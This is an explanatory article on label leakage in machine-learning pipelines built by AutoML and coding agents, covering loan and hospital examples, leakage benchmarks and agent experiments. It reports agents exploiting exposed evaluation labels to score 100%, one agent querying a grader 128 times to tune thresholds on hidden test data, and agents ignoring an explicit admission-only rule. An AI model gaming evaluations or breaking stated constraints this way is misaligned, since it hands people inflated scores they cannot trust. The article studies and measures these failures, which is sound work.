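# Label leakage in automated model-building: what instructions and checks prevent, and what they miss

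## What label leakage is and how an automated pipeline can cause it

Label leakage is an error in machine learning in which a predictive model, or the test of that model, uses information about the correct answers that would not be available in real use. A model with a leak scores well in testing but does worse on new cases, sometimes so much worse that it is useless. Data miners have long listed leakage among the worst mistakes in their field. Until recently, people made this mistake in analysis code they wrote themselves. Now coding agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps, choose the inputs, prepare the data and design the tests. AutoML, software that searches automatically over inputs, models and settings, sometimes with a language model, does the same, and both can introduce leakage at any of these steps.

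### A loan table

Suppose a bank wants to predict, when a customer applies for a loan, whether that customer will default. It has a table of 10,000 past loans, one per row. The columns give the applicant's income, the loan amount, years in the current job, the postcode, and "collection calls", the number of times the bank's collections department phoned the borrower. The last column shows whether the borrower defaulted, which happened on 500 of the loans. This column is the label, or target, which is the value the model should predict. The other columns are features.

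The bank cannot judge a model on the rows used to train it, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. The bank therefore trains models on 6,000 rows (the training data), compares them on another 2,000 (the validation data), and keeps the last 2,000 for one final score (the test data). The validation and test data together are called the held-out data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang et al., 2022) describes this three-way split as the most common arrangement. It explains that separate test data are needed because once someone bases a decision on an evaluation, the data in that evaluation have influenced the model, and a further score on the same data may be too optimistic.

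When rows are scarce, analysts often replace the fixed validation set with cross-validation. The bank would still set aside its 2,000 test rows. It would split the other 8,000 into five parts of 1,600, train on four parts and score on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used once for scoring, and average the five scores.

The bank makes collection calls only to borrowers who have missed payments, so every applicant has zero calls on the day of application. In the historical table, however, the collection-calls column holds each borrower's count as of the data export. A model trained on that table will learn that many calls mean default, and it will score very well in validation. When the bank uses the model on new applicants, who all have zero calls, it will rate nearly all of them as safe.

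### The definition, and the separation of learning from predicting

The usual definition of leakage, from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012), is the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) restates this in terms of prediction time, the moment when the model must give its answer in real use.

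Whether a model can legitimately use a column depends on what the model is for. If the bank wanted to predict, six months into each loan, which borrowers would default over the following year, calls from the first six months would be a legitimate feature and probably an excellent one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types but do not subdivide illegitimate features, because judging them requires knowledge of the particular problem. One of their examples is a model that predicts high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient takes drugs for it.

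Claudia Perlich, one of Kaufman's co-authors, explained in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data* why the usual safeguard, testing on held-out rows, does not catch such cases. A model that merely memorises its training rows scores much lower on the held-out rows. But the bank drew its held-out rows from the same table, so they contain the same collection calls. The leak therefore raises both the training score and the held-out score, leaving no gap between them.

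Kaufman and colleagues propose two steps to avoid leakage: managing the data in a disciplined way, then applying what they call a learn-predict separation. The first step largely means controlling dates. In a lecture recorded in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), Perlich asked for a timestamp on every entry and a strict cutoff before the event of interest. In the second step, the pipeline uses only the training data to learn the model and everything else it needs, including averages, scaling constants and the list of chosen columns. It then applies these to each held-out row without updating them, as it would to a new applicant.

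Sharma's notation gives a simple measure of a breach. Run the pipeline with the leak and call the result A_leak, the apparent score. Run it again on the same split without the leak and call the result A_safe, the leakage-free score. The inflation is

A_leak − A_safe.

### Four routes into the loan model

Collection calls are an example of feature leakage, in which an input column records, or is derived from, something that became known only after prediction time. University of Richmond's *Machine Learning Overview* warns against predicting whether to grant credit from a column that shows whether the customer made the first payment on time. LeDataSciFi's *Data Leakage Defined* gives a subtler example, a table that lists which employees recently dealt with each customer. If the latest contact was a specialist in troubled loans, the lender already suspected a default, so predicting one from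 that column gives the lender no new information.

Deleting the leaking column may not remove the leak. mathbabe's notes describe a competition to predict pneumonia from hospital records, in which each patient had up to four diagnosis codes. The organisers replaced the code for pneumonia with −1 and shifted the remaining codes to the left. A patient with only −1s must have had pneumonia and no other diagnosis, and a patient with no −1 almost certainly did not have pneumonia. This pattern was enough to win the competition. The bank has a similar problem if someone has already combined income and collection calls into a column named "risk score". To catch the leak, the bank needs the column's provenance, a record of which source columns it came from and when their values became known.

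Preprocessing leakage occurs when a data transformation is fitted on held-out rows as well as training rows. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of rescaling a feature to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum of the whole dataset, before splitting the data. If the bank does this with income, the richest applicant in the test data can help set the scale on which the model trains. This leaks a little information about the test applicants' incomes into training, but not their labels.

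Leakage is worse when the transformation uses the labels. Suppose the bank replaces each postcode with the default rate of all past loans in that postcode, a technique called target encoding, and computes those rates before splitting. In a postcode with two loans, one of them in the test data, the test borrower's own outcome makes up half of the feature's value. With c loans in the postcode, that outcome has a weight of about 1/c, so categories with few loans leak most. In Sharma's experiments, rescaling hardly moved the score on average, while target encoding clearly raised it. Splitting first and then fitting every transformation on the training rows alone prevents both mistakes.

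Validation leakage occurs when a split or selection procedure lets held-out rows influence the model tested on them. If some of the bank's customers took out two loans, a random split will put some customers' loans in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by identifying those customers. If the bank trains on loans from 2024 and tests on loans from 2022, the model has learned from data that didn't exist when the test loans were made. And if the bank uses all 10,000 rows to pick its ten most predictive columns before splitting the data, the test labels influence which features are selected.

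The most common form of leakage may also be the simplest, which is choosing between models by their test scores. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) shows how easily this happens with a few lines of ordinary code that train two models and score both on the test rows, leaving the analyst free to report the better one. Each score depends partly on the model's quality and partly on luck in the particular rows, so picking the higher score favours the luckier model. The bias grows with the number of candidates. Choosing on validation rows biases the winner's validation score in the same way, but this is acceptable as long as the bank reports the winner's test score instead.

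In the fourth route, the builder, human or machine, gets direct access to the held-out labels. At the bank, someone might leave a file with the test outcomes in the folder where the agent works. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, set up nearly this situation with US census data. They gave two agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 training rows and 200 evaluation rows with labels, and kept another 200 rows hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the score on the evaluation rows and asked for a better one. In all ten runs, the agent used those labels to score 100% on the evaluation rows, while mean accuracy on the hidden rows stayed near 81%.

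The same researchers then built 34 larger tasks from public competitions and ran 13 agents on them. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, marked 403 of 1,326 runs as exploiting the exposed labels. In about half of the rounds where this happened, the agent copied labels into its predictions, and in nearly half it trained on them. In a follow-up test, a few explicit words in the prompt against such shortcuts cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%, but the evaluation scores of the runs that still exploited the labels were worthless.

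Agents can also get labels over a network. *Glasseek* (2026) examines agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, where copies of the test questions and their answers are sometimes available. One of them, Agents-A1, had a leakage rate of 11.2%. Its accuracy on the affected questions was 91.6%, and it fell to 46.5% when the researchers blocked access to the leaked material. A scoring service can also leak labels, because each score reveals a little about them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that trained legitimate classifiers for network attacks but then used the evaluation service to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. The log shows 128 calls to the grader, and the agent kept the thresholds with the best accuracy on the hidden test. For the bank, this would mean setting the risk level at which it refuses a loan using the same loans that were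 meant to test that level.

Two other problems have similar names. A language model may have memorised a benchmark's questions and answers during pretraining. Changing the pipeline's code can't fix this, because the problem is in the model's training corpus. Privacy researchers also use "leakage" to mean that an outsider can extract or infer personal records from a trained model, which harms the people in the data but doesn't necessarily distort any score.

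### How often human experts make these errors

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews in which researchers checked published work in their own field for mistakes in machine learning. In 2023 they had 22 reviews covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The latest table, dated May 2024, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The figure was 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 4 of 12 in political science.

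Kapoor and Narayanan call their earlier count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. That count does not give a rate for science as a whole, since people are more likely to write such a review where they already suspect trouble. Their definition of leakage is also broader than the label leakage described here and includes, for instance, a test set that omits borderline patients and so makes diagnosis look easy. A narrower definition would exclude some of the 648, but many of the table's entries are familiar errors, such as missing test sets, preprocessing on all rows, and choosing features using the test labels.

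Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study examined civil war prediction, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a simple and much older method. One paper had filled in missing values using training and test data together, two had reused an imputed dataset incorrectly, and a fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as features. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the advantage of the complex models disappeared.

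### Two scores, worked out by hand

Most experiments on leakage report one of two scores, ROC AUC or AUPRC, and the two respond differently to a leak.

ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, here a default, above a random negative one. Suppose a model ranks six loans from highest to lowest predicted risk, and their outcomes in that order are: defaulted, repaid, defaulted, repaid, repaid, repaid. The two defaulters and four repayers make eight pairs. The first defaulter outranks all four repayers and the second outranks three, so ROC AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

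AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged loans that default, and recall is the share of defaulters the bank has flagged. The curve plots precision against recall as the bank flags more loans. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list and average the precision at each defaulter. Precision is 1/1 at the first defaulter and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83.

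Defaults are rarer than that in practice. If we replace each repaid loan with ten identical copies, two of the 42 loans are defaults. ROC AUC is still 0.875 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs is unchanged. But ten repaid loans now rank between the two defaults, so precision at the second default falls to 2/12 and AUPRC drops to 0.58.

Adding collection calls moves the second defaulter up to second place, which brings both scores to 1. The leak has raised ROC AUC by 0.125 and AUPRC by 0.42. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in hospital data, where removing the leaking features consistently lowered AUPRC more than ROC AUC. They point out that ranking models by ROC AUC can therefore hide a leak. They compare AUPRC only within a single dataset because the share of patients who died ranged from 0.52% in one to about 8% in another.

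### Why a search for a higher score finds leaks

AutoML programs and coding agents usually repeat some version of the same loop. They change something, train the model, measure the validation score, and keep the change if the score went up. Suppose the bank's model has a validation ROC AUC of 0.74. Adding the postcode brings it to 0.75, and adding collection calls brings it to 0.97. The loop keeps collection calls because they raised the score, which contains no information about when the bank made those calls.

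An automated pipeline can exploit leaks even when nobody intends to cheat and no language model is involved. Bao and colleagues tested forward selection, an old procedure that starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the score most. They left columns recorded after prediction time among the candidates, and the procedure chose them. When they set it to maximise AUPRC instead of ROC AUC, it selected the same leaks in all ten runs. Perlich had made much the same point about models in general in her 2012 lecture, saying that even an analyst who has not noticed a leak will exploit it, because the model does so automatically.

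Leakage is more likely to affect the final model when a program searches many features and pipelines. A program that tries every column will reach the leaky one and probably find that it predicts best, whereas an analyst who tries three sets of features may never use it. Choosing the best-scoring pipeline also favours small leaks. If twenty pipelines are equally good but one computed its postcode rates on the whole table, the leak gives that pipeline a scoring advantage and a fair chance of being the one the bank adopts. *SpecBench* (2026) offers some evidence of this effect in software writing, where programs were scored by the share of visible tests they passed. Among runs of the agent Codex, the gap between visible and hidden test results was widest under a search strategy that kept the best-scoring candidate. The comparison covers only a few search strategies, so it is suggestive at most.

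According to Roth, language models add a further weakness because they imitate the example code they learned from. Most of that code evaluates on the test set, so the code they write tends to do so too. They also have an advantage over forward selection because they can interpret column names. A model with some knowledge of lending can infer what "collection calls" means and when such calls happen, provided the column is accurately named and something in the task prompts the agent to check.

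Human analysts can also catch leakage by doubting a score that looks too good. Perlich recalled a competition to predict whether the stock market would rise or fall in which the winning entry had an AUC of 0.999. In the later interview, she said the highest AUC she would believe for such a task was about 0.55. An automated loop that only maximises its score counts 0.999 as a success unless somebody writes in a limit. Chen and colleagues found that many of their GPT agents stopped soon after reaching a perfect score on the exposed labels, having done little work on the model itself.

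## How much different kinds of leakage inflate a score

A search that keeps whatever raises its score will favour large leaks over small ones, so it helps to know how large each kind tends to be. Sharma's benchmark measures five kinds of leak under the same conditions. It uses eight datasets, six public and two synthetic, each with a yes-or-no label and between 150 and 6,366 rows. Sharma trained three kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from every column; a nearest-neighbour model, in which the five most similar training rows vote; and a random forest, which combines 50 decision trees. Testing the five leaks on five random splits, each holding out a quarter of the rows, gives 8 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 600 comparisons.

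### Five leaks, each with a clean twin

Each comparison pairs a leaky run with a clean run of the same model on the same split. Without this pairing, random variation could easily hide the leak's effect. In one dataset, the task is to recognise a species of iris, and each test set holds 38 flowers, about 13 of them from that species. If the model ranks just one of those 13 below half of the other flowers, ROC AUC drops by about 4 points (0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale), which is more than any leak in the benchmark adds on average. When both runs are tested on the same hard-to-classify flower, most of its effect on the difference between their scores cancels. Sharma also left the models untuned, because tuning would have added another layer of selection.

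Scaling and median imputation use no labels. In the scaling runs, the leaky pipeline computed each column's mean and spread from all rows instead of only the training rows. For imputation, Sharma deleted a fifth of the values at random, and the leaky pipeline filled the gaps with medians from all rows.

The other three leaks do expose test labels. For duplication, Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows, labels included, into the training data. For feature selection, Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of noise to each dataset and kept the 25 columns most closely related to the label. The leaky pipeline measured that relationship on all rows, including the test rows. For target encoding, Sharma added a random category with about five rows per value, and the leaky pipeline encoded it using the labels of the whole table. Because the category is unrelated to the label, any consistent gain from it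 must come from the encoding.

| Leak | Mean inflation (ROC AUC points) | 95% interval | Datasets where the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 |
| Feature selection | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 |
| Duplicated rows | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 |
| Scaling | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 |
| Median imputation | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 |

Each leak has 120 comparisons, but runs on the same dataset resemble one another, so they aren't independent evidence. Sharma therefore averaged the comparisons within each dataset and based the intervals and significance tests on the eight averages. The strongest possible result is a rise in all eight, which would happen by chance once in 2⁸ = 256 times. Multiplying that probability by five, because the benchmark tests five leaks, gives p = 0.02 for target encoding. The corresponding values for feature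 selection and duplication are both 0.03. The intervals overlap heavily, so the order of these three leaks could easily change with other datasets.

### One held-out label in a category of two, and of fifty

In the earlier bank example, the postcode has two past loans, one in the training data and one in the test data. If the training loan was repaid (0), the leaky encoding is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 when the test borrower defaulted (1) and 0 when they did not. The clean encoding uses only the training loan, so it is 0 either way.

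Now suppose the postcode has fifty loans and two of the other 49 borrowers defaulted. The leaky value is 3/50 = 0.06 if the test borrower defaulted and 2/50 = 0.04 if not. In general, if a category has c rows and the other labels add up to S, a held-out row with label y gets the value

(S + y)/c,

so changing y from 0 to 1 moves the value by 1/c. That is 0.5 for two rows and 0.02 for fifty. Many pipelines, including Sharma's, also pull small categories towards the overall average, which makes the weight somewhat smaller than 1/c.

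Sharma varied the category size for logistic regression and found that the average inflation fell from 5.87 points at two rows per category to 2.87 at five, 1.24 at ten, 0.84 at twenty and 0.61 at fifty. The label's weight fell 25-fold over that range, but the inflation fell only about tenfold. The two can fall at different rates because ROC AUC depends on how the model ranks rows. The random scatter from the other labels in a category also shrinks as the category grows, so a small shift remains easier to detect than its size suggests. Without smoothing, the ratio of shift to scatter is proportional to 1/√(c − 1) for a category of c rows, which falls sevenfold between two rows and fifty.

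For the test score to rise, the model must also learn to rely on the leaky column. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens when the leak reaches only the training rows. If every row has its own category, such as a customer number, and each training row's encoding includes its own label, the model can classify the training rows perfectly from that column alone. New customers have no history, so their encoding is just the overall average, and if customer numbers carry no real information, the model does no better than chance. This mistake would show up immediately on a clean held-out set. In Sharma's leaky runs, the test rows' encodings also contain their own labels, so the pattern the model learned in training still holds in the test.

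Language models make this mistake when they write features. In *TabDAG*, Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash propose feature code under a rule that a training row's own label must not affect its features. Before fitting any model, their software changed the labels of individual rows, reran the code, and rejected it if those rows' features changed. Among the failures the researchers could inspect, this check had rejected 16 candidates when the model made constrained edits to an existing program, and 59 and 89 when it rewrote the whole program in each of two other formats. These counts cover only some failures, so they don't give a rate, but they show that the rule alone was not enough. Even with the check, a later screen of the winning programs led the researchers to redo the selection of free-form Python programs for one dataset.

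### The same leak in different models and datasets

Duplicated rows added 2.55 points to the random forest's score, 1.35 to the nearest-neighbour model's and 0.65 to logistic regression's. A forest can memorise a training row's label by setting aside a small region around that row. In the nearest-neighbour model the copy has only one vote in five, and logistic regression has a single weight per column, so it can memorise little. Feature selection added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but only 0.74 for the forest. Sharma suggests that the forest gained less because it can largely ignore irrelevant columns. Target encoding affected all three about equally.

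Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, confirmed the pattern for duplicates in a much larger collection of 2,047 datasets, also by pairing leaky and clean runs. As the share of duplicated rows rose from 5% to 30%, the difference in inflation between logistic regression and an unrestricted decision tree widened from 1.1 points to 6.4. An AutoML program compares models by score, so if the training data contains copies of validation rows, the program may pick a forest over a logistic regression that would do better on new cases.

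Inflation varies even more across datasets than across models. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the clean models had an average ROC AUC of 0.703. It added 0.01 on a wine dataset, but the clean average there was already 0.997, so no leak could have added more than 0.3 points. Five of Sharma's eight datasets have clean averages above 0.95, which leaves little room for inflation, and target encoding added less than one point on each. On the three harder datasets, it added between 2.98 and 9.79 points. The headline figure of 2.42 averages these two groups together, and would be about 1.4 without the affairs survey.

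Leaky feature selection added 4.94 points on the iris data, although the ordinary clean average was 0.991. This still fits the rule, because Sharma had added 150 noise columns to the four real ones for that experiment. A score cannot exceed 1, so the clean runs with noise must have averaged about 0.95 or less, which left room for the leak to raise the score. For the bank, whose loan model had a validation ROC AUC of 0.74, the harder datasets are the better guide.

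### Why preprocessing without labels can still mislead

Leakage from scaling and median imputation barely changed Sharma's scores. With a hundred or more training rows, the training mean is usually close to the mean of the whole table, so the leaky and clean pipelines give the model almost the same numbers. Sharma included a random forest, which is unaffected by scaling, as a control in the scaling runs. Roth also found that leakage from scaling had an average effect of zero.

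Those results come from ordinary tables with random splits. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing without labels can bias a validation score in either direction, sometimes by a lot. One of its examples is merging rare categories, a common practice.

Suppose there are 20 equally common postcodes, and the quantity to predict is identical for every row in a postcode. An analyst has 20 training rows and one validation row, and merges every postcode that appears only once among these 21 rows into a "rare" group. The model predicts the overall average for that group and the correct value for every other postcode, because that value is in the training data. The validation row counts towards its own postcode's total, so one matching training row keeps that postcode out of the rare group. The chance of no match is (19/20)²⁰,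 or 36%. A new row from outside the table needs two matches among the 21 rows, and the chance of fewer than two is 72%. The expected error on new rows is twice the expected validation error, even though the analyst never looked at a label when merging. With noisier labels, the expected validation error can instead be higher than the expected error on new rows.

Moscovich and Rosset also examined keeping only the columns with the highest variance before cross-validation, a step that a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, had called safe. In every setting they simulated, this made the validation error too high. The filter favours columns in which the validation rows happen to have extreme values, and the model tends to make larger errors on those rows. With 100 columns and 20 to 25 training rows, a useful model looked worse than one that always predicted zero, so an analyst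 or a search program would have discarded the better model. The bias disappears as the number of rows grows with the columns fixed, but it increases if only the number of columns grows. Preprocessing the whole dataset before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset found it in seven of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation.

Scaling can also inflate a score when groups of rows differ. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 240 rows in batches that differ in their measurements and their share of positive cases. Accuracy was 88.3% (28 errors) with scaling over all rows, compared with 82.5% (42 errors) with scaling within each training fold.

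*fastml* (Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu, 2026) also reports that preprocessing before the split substantially inflates the score, but leakage probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The study simulated ten sites, each with its own offset in the measurements, and held out one site at a time. The leaky pipeline scaled the data within each site before splitting, while the clean one learned a single overall scale from the training sites. Scaling within a site removes its offset, which a single overall scale cannot do, so the pipelines differ in more than when they scale the data. A new hospital could legitimately scale its own data within the site if it had collected a batch of unlabelled records before making any predictions.

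### Wider tables, repeated choices and dates

Sharma's figures describe small tables and, for feature selection and target encoding, depend on columns that Sharma made up. Roth's collection, where the median dataset has about 1,900 rows, offers a partial check. On 1,208 datasets that already had categorical columns, leaky target encoding added 2.1 points, close to Sharma's 2.42. The effect of leaky feature selection varied with the table's shape, averaging only 0.1 points in 72 datasets with fewer columns than rows and 1.8 in 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows. Sharma's noise columns pushed several small datasets well above one column for every ten rows, so the 1.93 points Sharma found for feature selection are a poor guide to tables with many rows and few columns.

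Sharma did no tuning, so the benchmark also doesn't measure the effect of choosing models by their test scores. Roth chose the best of ten configurations by test score and scored 4.0 points higher on average than with one picked at random. Some of that gain is real, because the configuration with the best test score is often better. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size and under 10% at 100,000 rows, though this assumes that differences between random seeds are pure noise.

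Sharma's random splits also cannot reveal leakage over time or between related records. In 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth compared random splits with splits that train on earlier rows and test on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. Random splits scored 2.3 points higher on average, but they scored higher in only eight of the 14 datasets, and the gap in one fraud dataset was 12 points. Roth tested leakage between related records in only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, where allowing the same advertisement on both sides of the split added about one point. Sharma also did not test columns recorded after the outcome, which can inflate a score far more. In the hospital results that Bao and colleagues used to calibrate LeakBench, such columns raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444.

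## Clinical prediction agents told to use only admission data

Bao and colleagues built LeakBench to test whether agents use columns recorded after prediction time, and whether an instruction or an automatic check stops them. An agent receives a table of past hospital admissions, chooses which columns to use, and trains a model to predict which patients will die in hospital. Doctors would need the prediction when the patient arrives, but the table also describes the rest of the stay, including its length, procedures and any complications.

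Human researchers often use data that would not be available at the time of prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. Of the 92 studies that predicted an outcome of the current admission, 37 used diagnosis codes from that admission. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, and the database documentation explicitly warns against this use. When Ramadan and colleagues trained three models on the codes alone, all three predicted death in hospital with a ROC AUC of at least 0.97. Brain death and palliative care were among the most predictive codes.

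A single leaking column is easier to miss. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) corrected their earlier model of deaths in intensive care. The model was supposed to make its prediction 48 hours after admission, but its inputs included the total length of the stay, stored beside the patient's age and sex. An audit found the error after they had released a preprint.

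### Three sets of hospital records

LeakBench uses one synthetic dataset and two real ones. The synthetic data imitate records from several hospitals and have a death rate of about 8%. Bao and colleagues wrote the program that generates the data, so they know exactly which columns leak. Three do, including length of stay, and the researchers tuned them to raise AUPRC by the amount they had measured in real hospital records.

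The MIMIC-IV data cover 430,731 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. Here the leaking columns are late laboratory measurements, length of stay and procedures. The multi-hospital data cover 1,793,961 admissions to 12 hospitals, with a death rate of 0.52%. They come from the front page of each inpatient record, where a flag on each diagnosis shows whether the patient had the condition on admission or developed it later. The researchers excluded two other hospitals because their recorded death rates were implausibly low, but including them did not change the conclusions.

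Real patient records could not go to outside companies, so only locally run models used them. All results below for commercial models, including all the tests of instructions, therefore come from synthetic patients.

On each dataset, the agent sees only training and validation rows. The researchers score its final model on the test rows, then refit it without the leaking columns to get the leakage-free score.

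Forward selection selected all three synthetic leaks in all ten runs scored by ROC AUC and all ten scored by AUPRC. The first leak entered the model after an average of 2.8 steps with ROC AUC and 2.6 with AUPRC, so changing the score did not delay it. In a matching set of ten runs, the resulting models had an average AUPRC of 0.466, which fell to 0.291 without the leaks. An AutoML program that compared models by cross-validation also chose leaking columns.

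Four small language models, each tested once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that stressed accuracy, also picked leaking columns in all eight runs. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, picked only two. Forward selection makes the same choice, so these results don't require an explanation specific to language models.

### Why ROC AUC hides most of the leak

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking columns added 0.38 to AUPRC but only 0.07 to ROC AUC. The ROC AUC gain is still large compared with the average of about 0.02 for target encoding in Sharma's benchmark. But a reviewer who sees only the final ROC AUC has no leak-free score to compare it with, and could easily attribute the gain to good modelling.

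McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived a pair of formulas that explain the difference. For each patient who died, set the alarm threshold at that patient's predicted risk. The false positive rate is the share of survivors above the threshold, and the firing rate is the share of all patients above it. Averaging over the patients who died gives

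ROC AUC = 1 − average(false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of survivors) × average(false positive rate / firing rate).

Suppose a model ranks 10,000 admissions by predicted risk of death, and 200 of the patients died, the same death rate as in MIMIC-IV. Without the leak, 490 of the 9,800 survivors rank above the patient who is 100th among those who died. The false positive rate at that point is 5%, so this patient contributes 0.95 to the ROC AUC average. An alarm for this patient and everyone ranked higher would flag 590 people, 100 of whom died, so precision is 0.17. If the leak moves all but 98 of those 490 survivors below the patient, the patient's ROC AUC contribution rises by only 0.04, to 0.99. Precision rises to 0.51 (100/198), because the survivors who moved down had made up most of the flagged group.

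AUPRC is not always the better score for rare outcomes, though many papers claim that it is. McDermott and colleagues show that it gives more weight to corrections near the top of the ranking, while ROC AUC weights all corrections equally. A leak that pushes dying patients to the very top, as in this example, therefore affects AUPRC more than a leak that mainly reorders patients at moderate risk. AUPRC alone cannot identify a leak, since 0.466 looks like a good result until someone refits the model without the later columns.

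The inflated score also exaggerates how useful a model would be on the ward. Bao and colleagues measured this usefulness as net benefit, which is the number of deaths a model correctly flags minus a penalty for each false alarm, divided by the number of admissions. At a risk threshold of 5%, the penalty is 0.05/0.95, so 19 false alarms cancel one correct flag. The leaky MIMIC-IV model appeared to have a net benefit of 0.0138, equivalent to flagging 138 deaths per 10,000 admissions with no false alarms. Without the leaking columns, the equivalent was 85 deaths per 10,000 admissions.

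### What four instructions did in August 2026

The researchers tested whether telling an agent the rule was enough by running two commercial models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, on ten versions of the synthetic task. Both models were already old in August 2026. Each agent could inspect the data with Python for up to five steps before choosing its columns and model. The first prompt asked for the highest ROC AUC and did not mention a prediction time. Each later condition kept the previous wording and added one thing.

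| Condition | What it added | DeepSeek V3: runs with a leak (95% interval) | GPT-4o: runs with a leak (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Maximise ROC AUC | 10/10 (69–100%) | 10/10 (69–100%) |
| Explicit constraint | Predict at admission and use no later information | 9/10 (55–100%) | 4/10 (12–74%) |
| Constraint plus audit warning | A verifier will check for leakage | 5/10 (19–81%) | 0/10 (0–31%) |
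| Verifier feedback | The verifier reports violations and the agent may revise | 0/10 (0–31%) | 0/10 (0–31%) |

The instruction to use only admission data made a clear difference only for GPT-4o. The same ten task versions were run with and without the instruction, and with it GPT-4o stopped leaking on six and started leaking on none. If the instruction had no effect, the probability that all six changes would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. DeepSeek stopped leaking on only one version, which could easily be chance.

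Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often an agent leaks. A result of 0/10 does not rule out fairly frequent leaks, because an agent that leaks 31% of the time would still get through ten runs without a leak about once in 40 attempts. The audit warning may have helped by acting as a threat, or simply by reminding the agent to think about leakage.

DeepSeek's nine leaks under the explicit constraint are LeakBench's strongest evidence of an agent breaking a stated rule, but the raw transcripts no longer exist. The surviving summaries do not show whether the agent ignored the rule, forgot it or wrongly believed the columns were available at admission, and these errors would need different remedies.

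### The September 2026 runs

In September, Bao and colleagues repeated the first two conditions with newer models and kept full transcripts. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra each leaked in 10 of 10 runs without the constraint and in 0 of 10 with it. If the constraint had no effect, the probability of all ten changes going in the same direction would be about 0.002 for each model. With the constraint, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 31% for each.

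The main DeepSeek result comes from a second batch of runs. In the first batch, which limited the agent to five steps, the software could not read the final answer in seven of ten unconstrained runs and two of ten constrained runs. All three readable unconstrained answers leaked, and none of the eight readable constrained answers did. The researchers raised the limit to eight steps, requested the model under a different name, and reran the batch. They chose the new batch as the main result only after seeing that more answers were readable. Choosing it afterward is a weakness in the design, but it probably did not create the effect, because even if both unreadable constrained answers in the first batch had leaked, the rate would have been 2/10, compared with at least 3/10 without the constraint.

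Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in any of its three runs in each condition. It worked in a folder that held only the data and the task. It confirmed that the later columns raised ROC AUC, then excluded them because they would not be available at admission. Nobody had told it to predict at admission in the unconstrained runs, so it must have inferred this from the task. Three runs are too few to estimate a leakage rate, since an interval calculated the same way would run from 0 to 71%. An earlier Claude model leaked in all four unconstrained runs, but on a different version of the task.

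The agents followed the rule better in September than in August, but the comparison cannot show whether the newer models were the reason, because the number of steps and some of the settings sent to the companies' servers also changed. The researchers did not repeat the audit warning or the verifier feedback with the newer models.

### An unstated constraint and a broken one

If the task never states a prediction time, an agent that uses the length-of-stay column has done what the task asked. Someone trying to explain past deaths rather than predict new ones could reasonably use that column. The error is in the objective, and its author can correct it by adding a sentence stating the prediction time. If the task says to predict at admission and the agent still uses length of stay, it has broken an instruction. Repeating the instruction may help, but someone also needs to check the result.

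The usual names for these errors can obscure the difference between them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines specification gaming as satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By that definition, the unconstrained LeakBench runs are specification gaming, but a run that ignores the admission rule is not, because it violates the literal wording. Bao and colleagues instead call the unconstrained runs objective misspecification and describe breaking the explicit rule as closer to specification gaming. They use "reward hacking" for any case where an agent chooses invalid columns because those columns raise its validation score, and they make no claim about intent.

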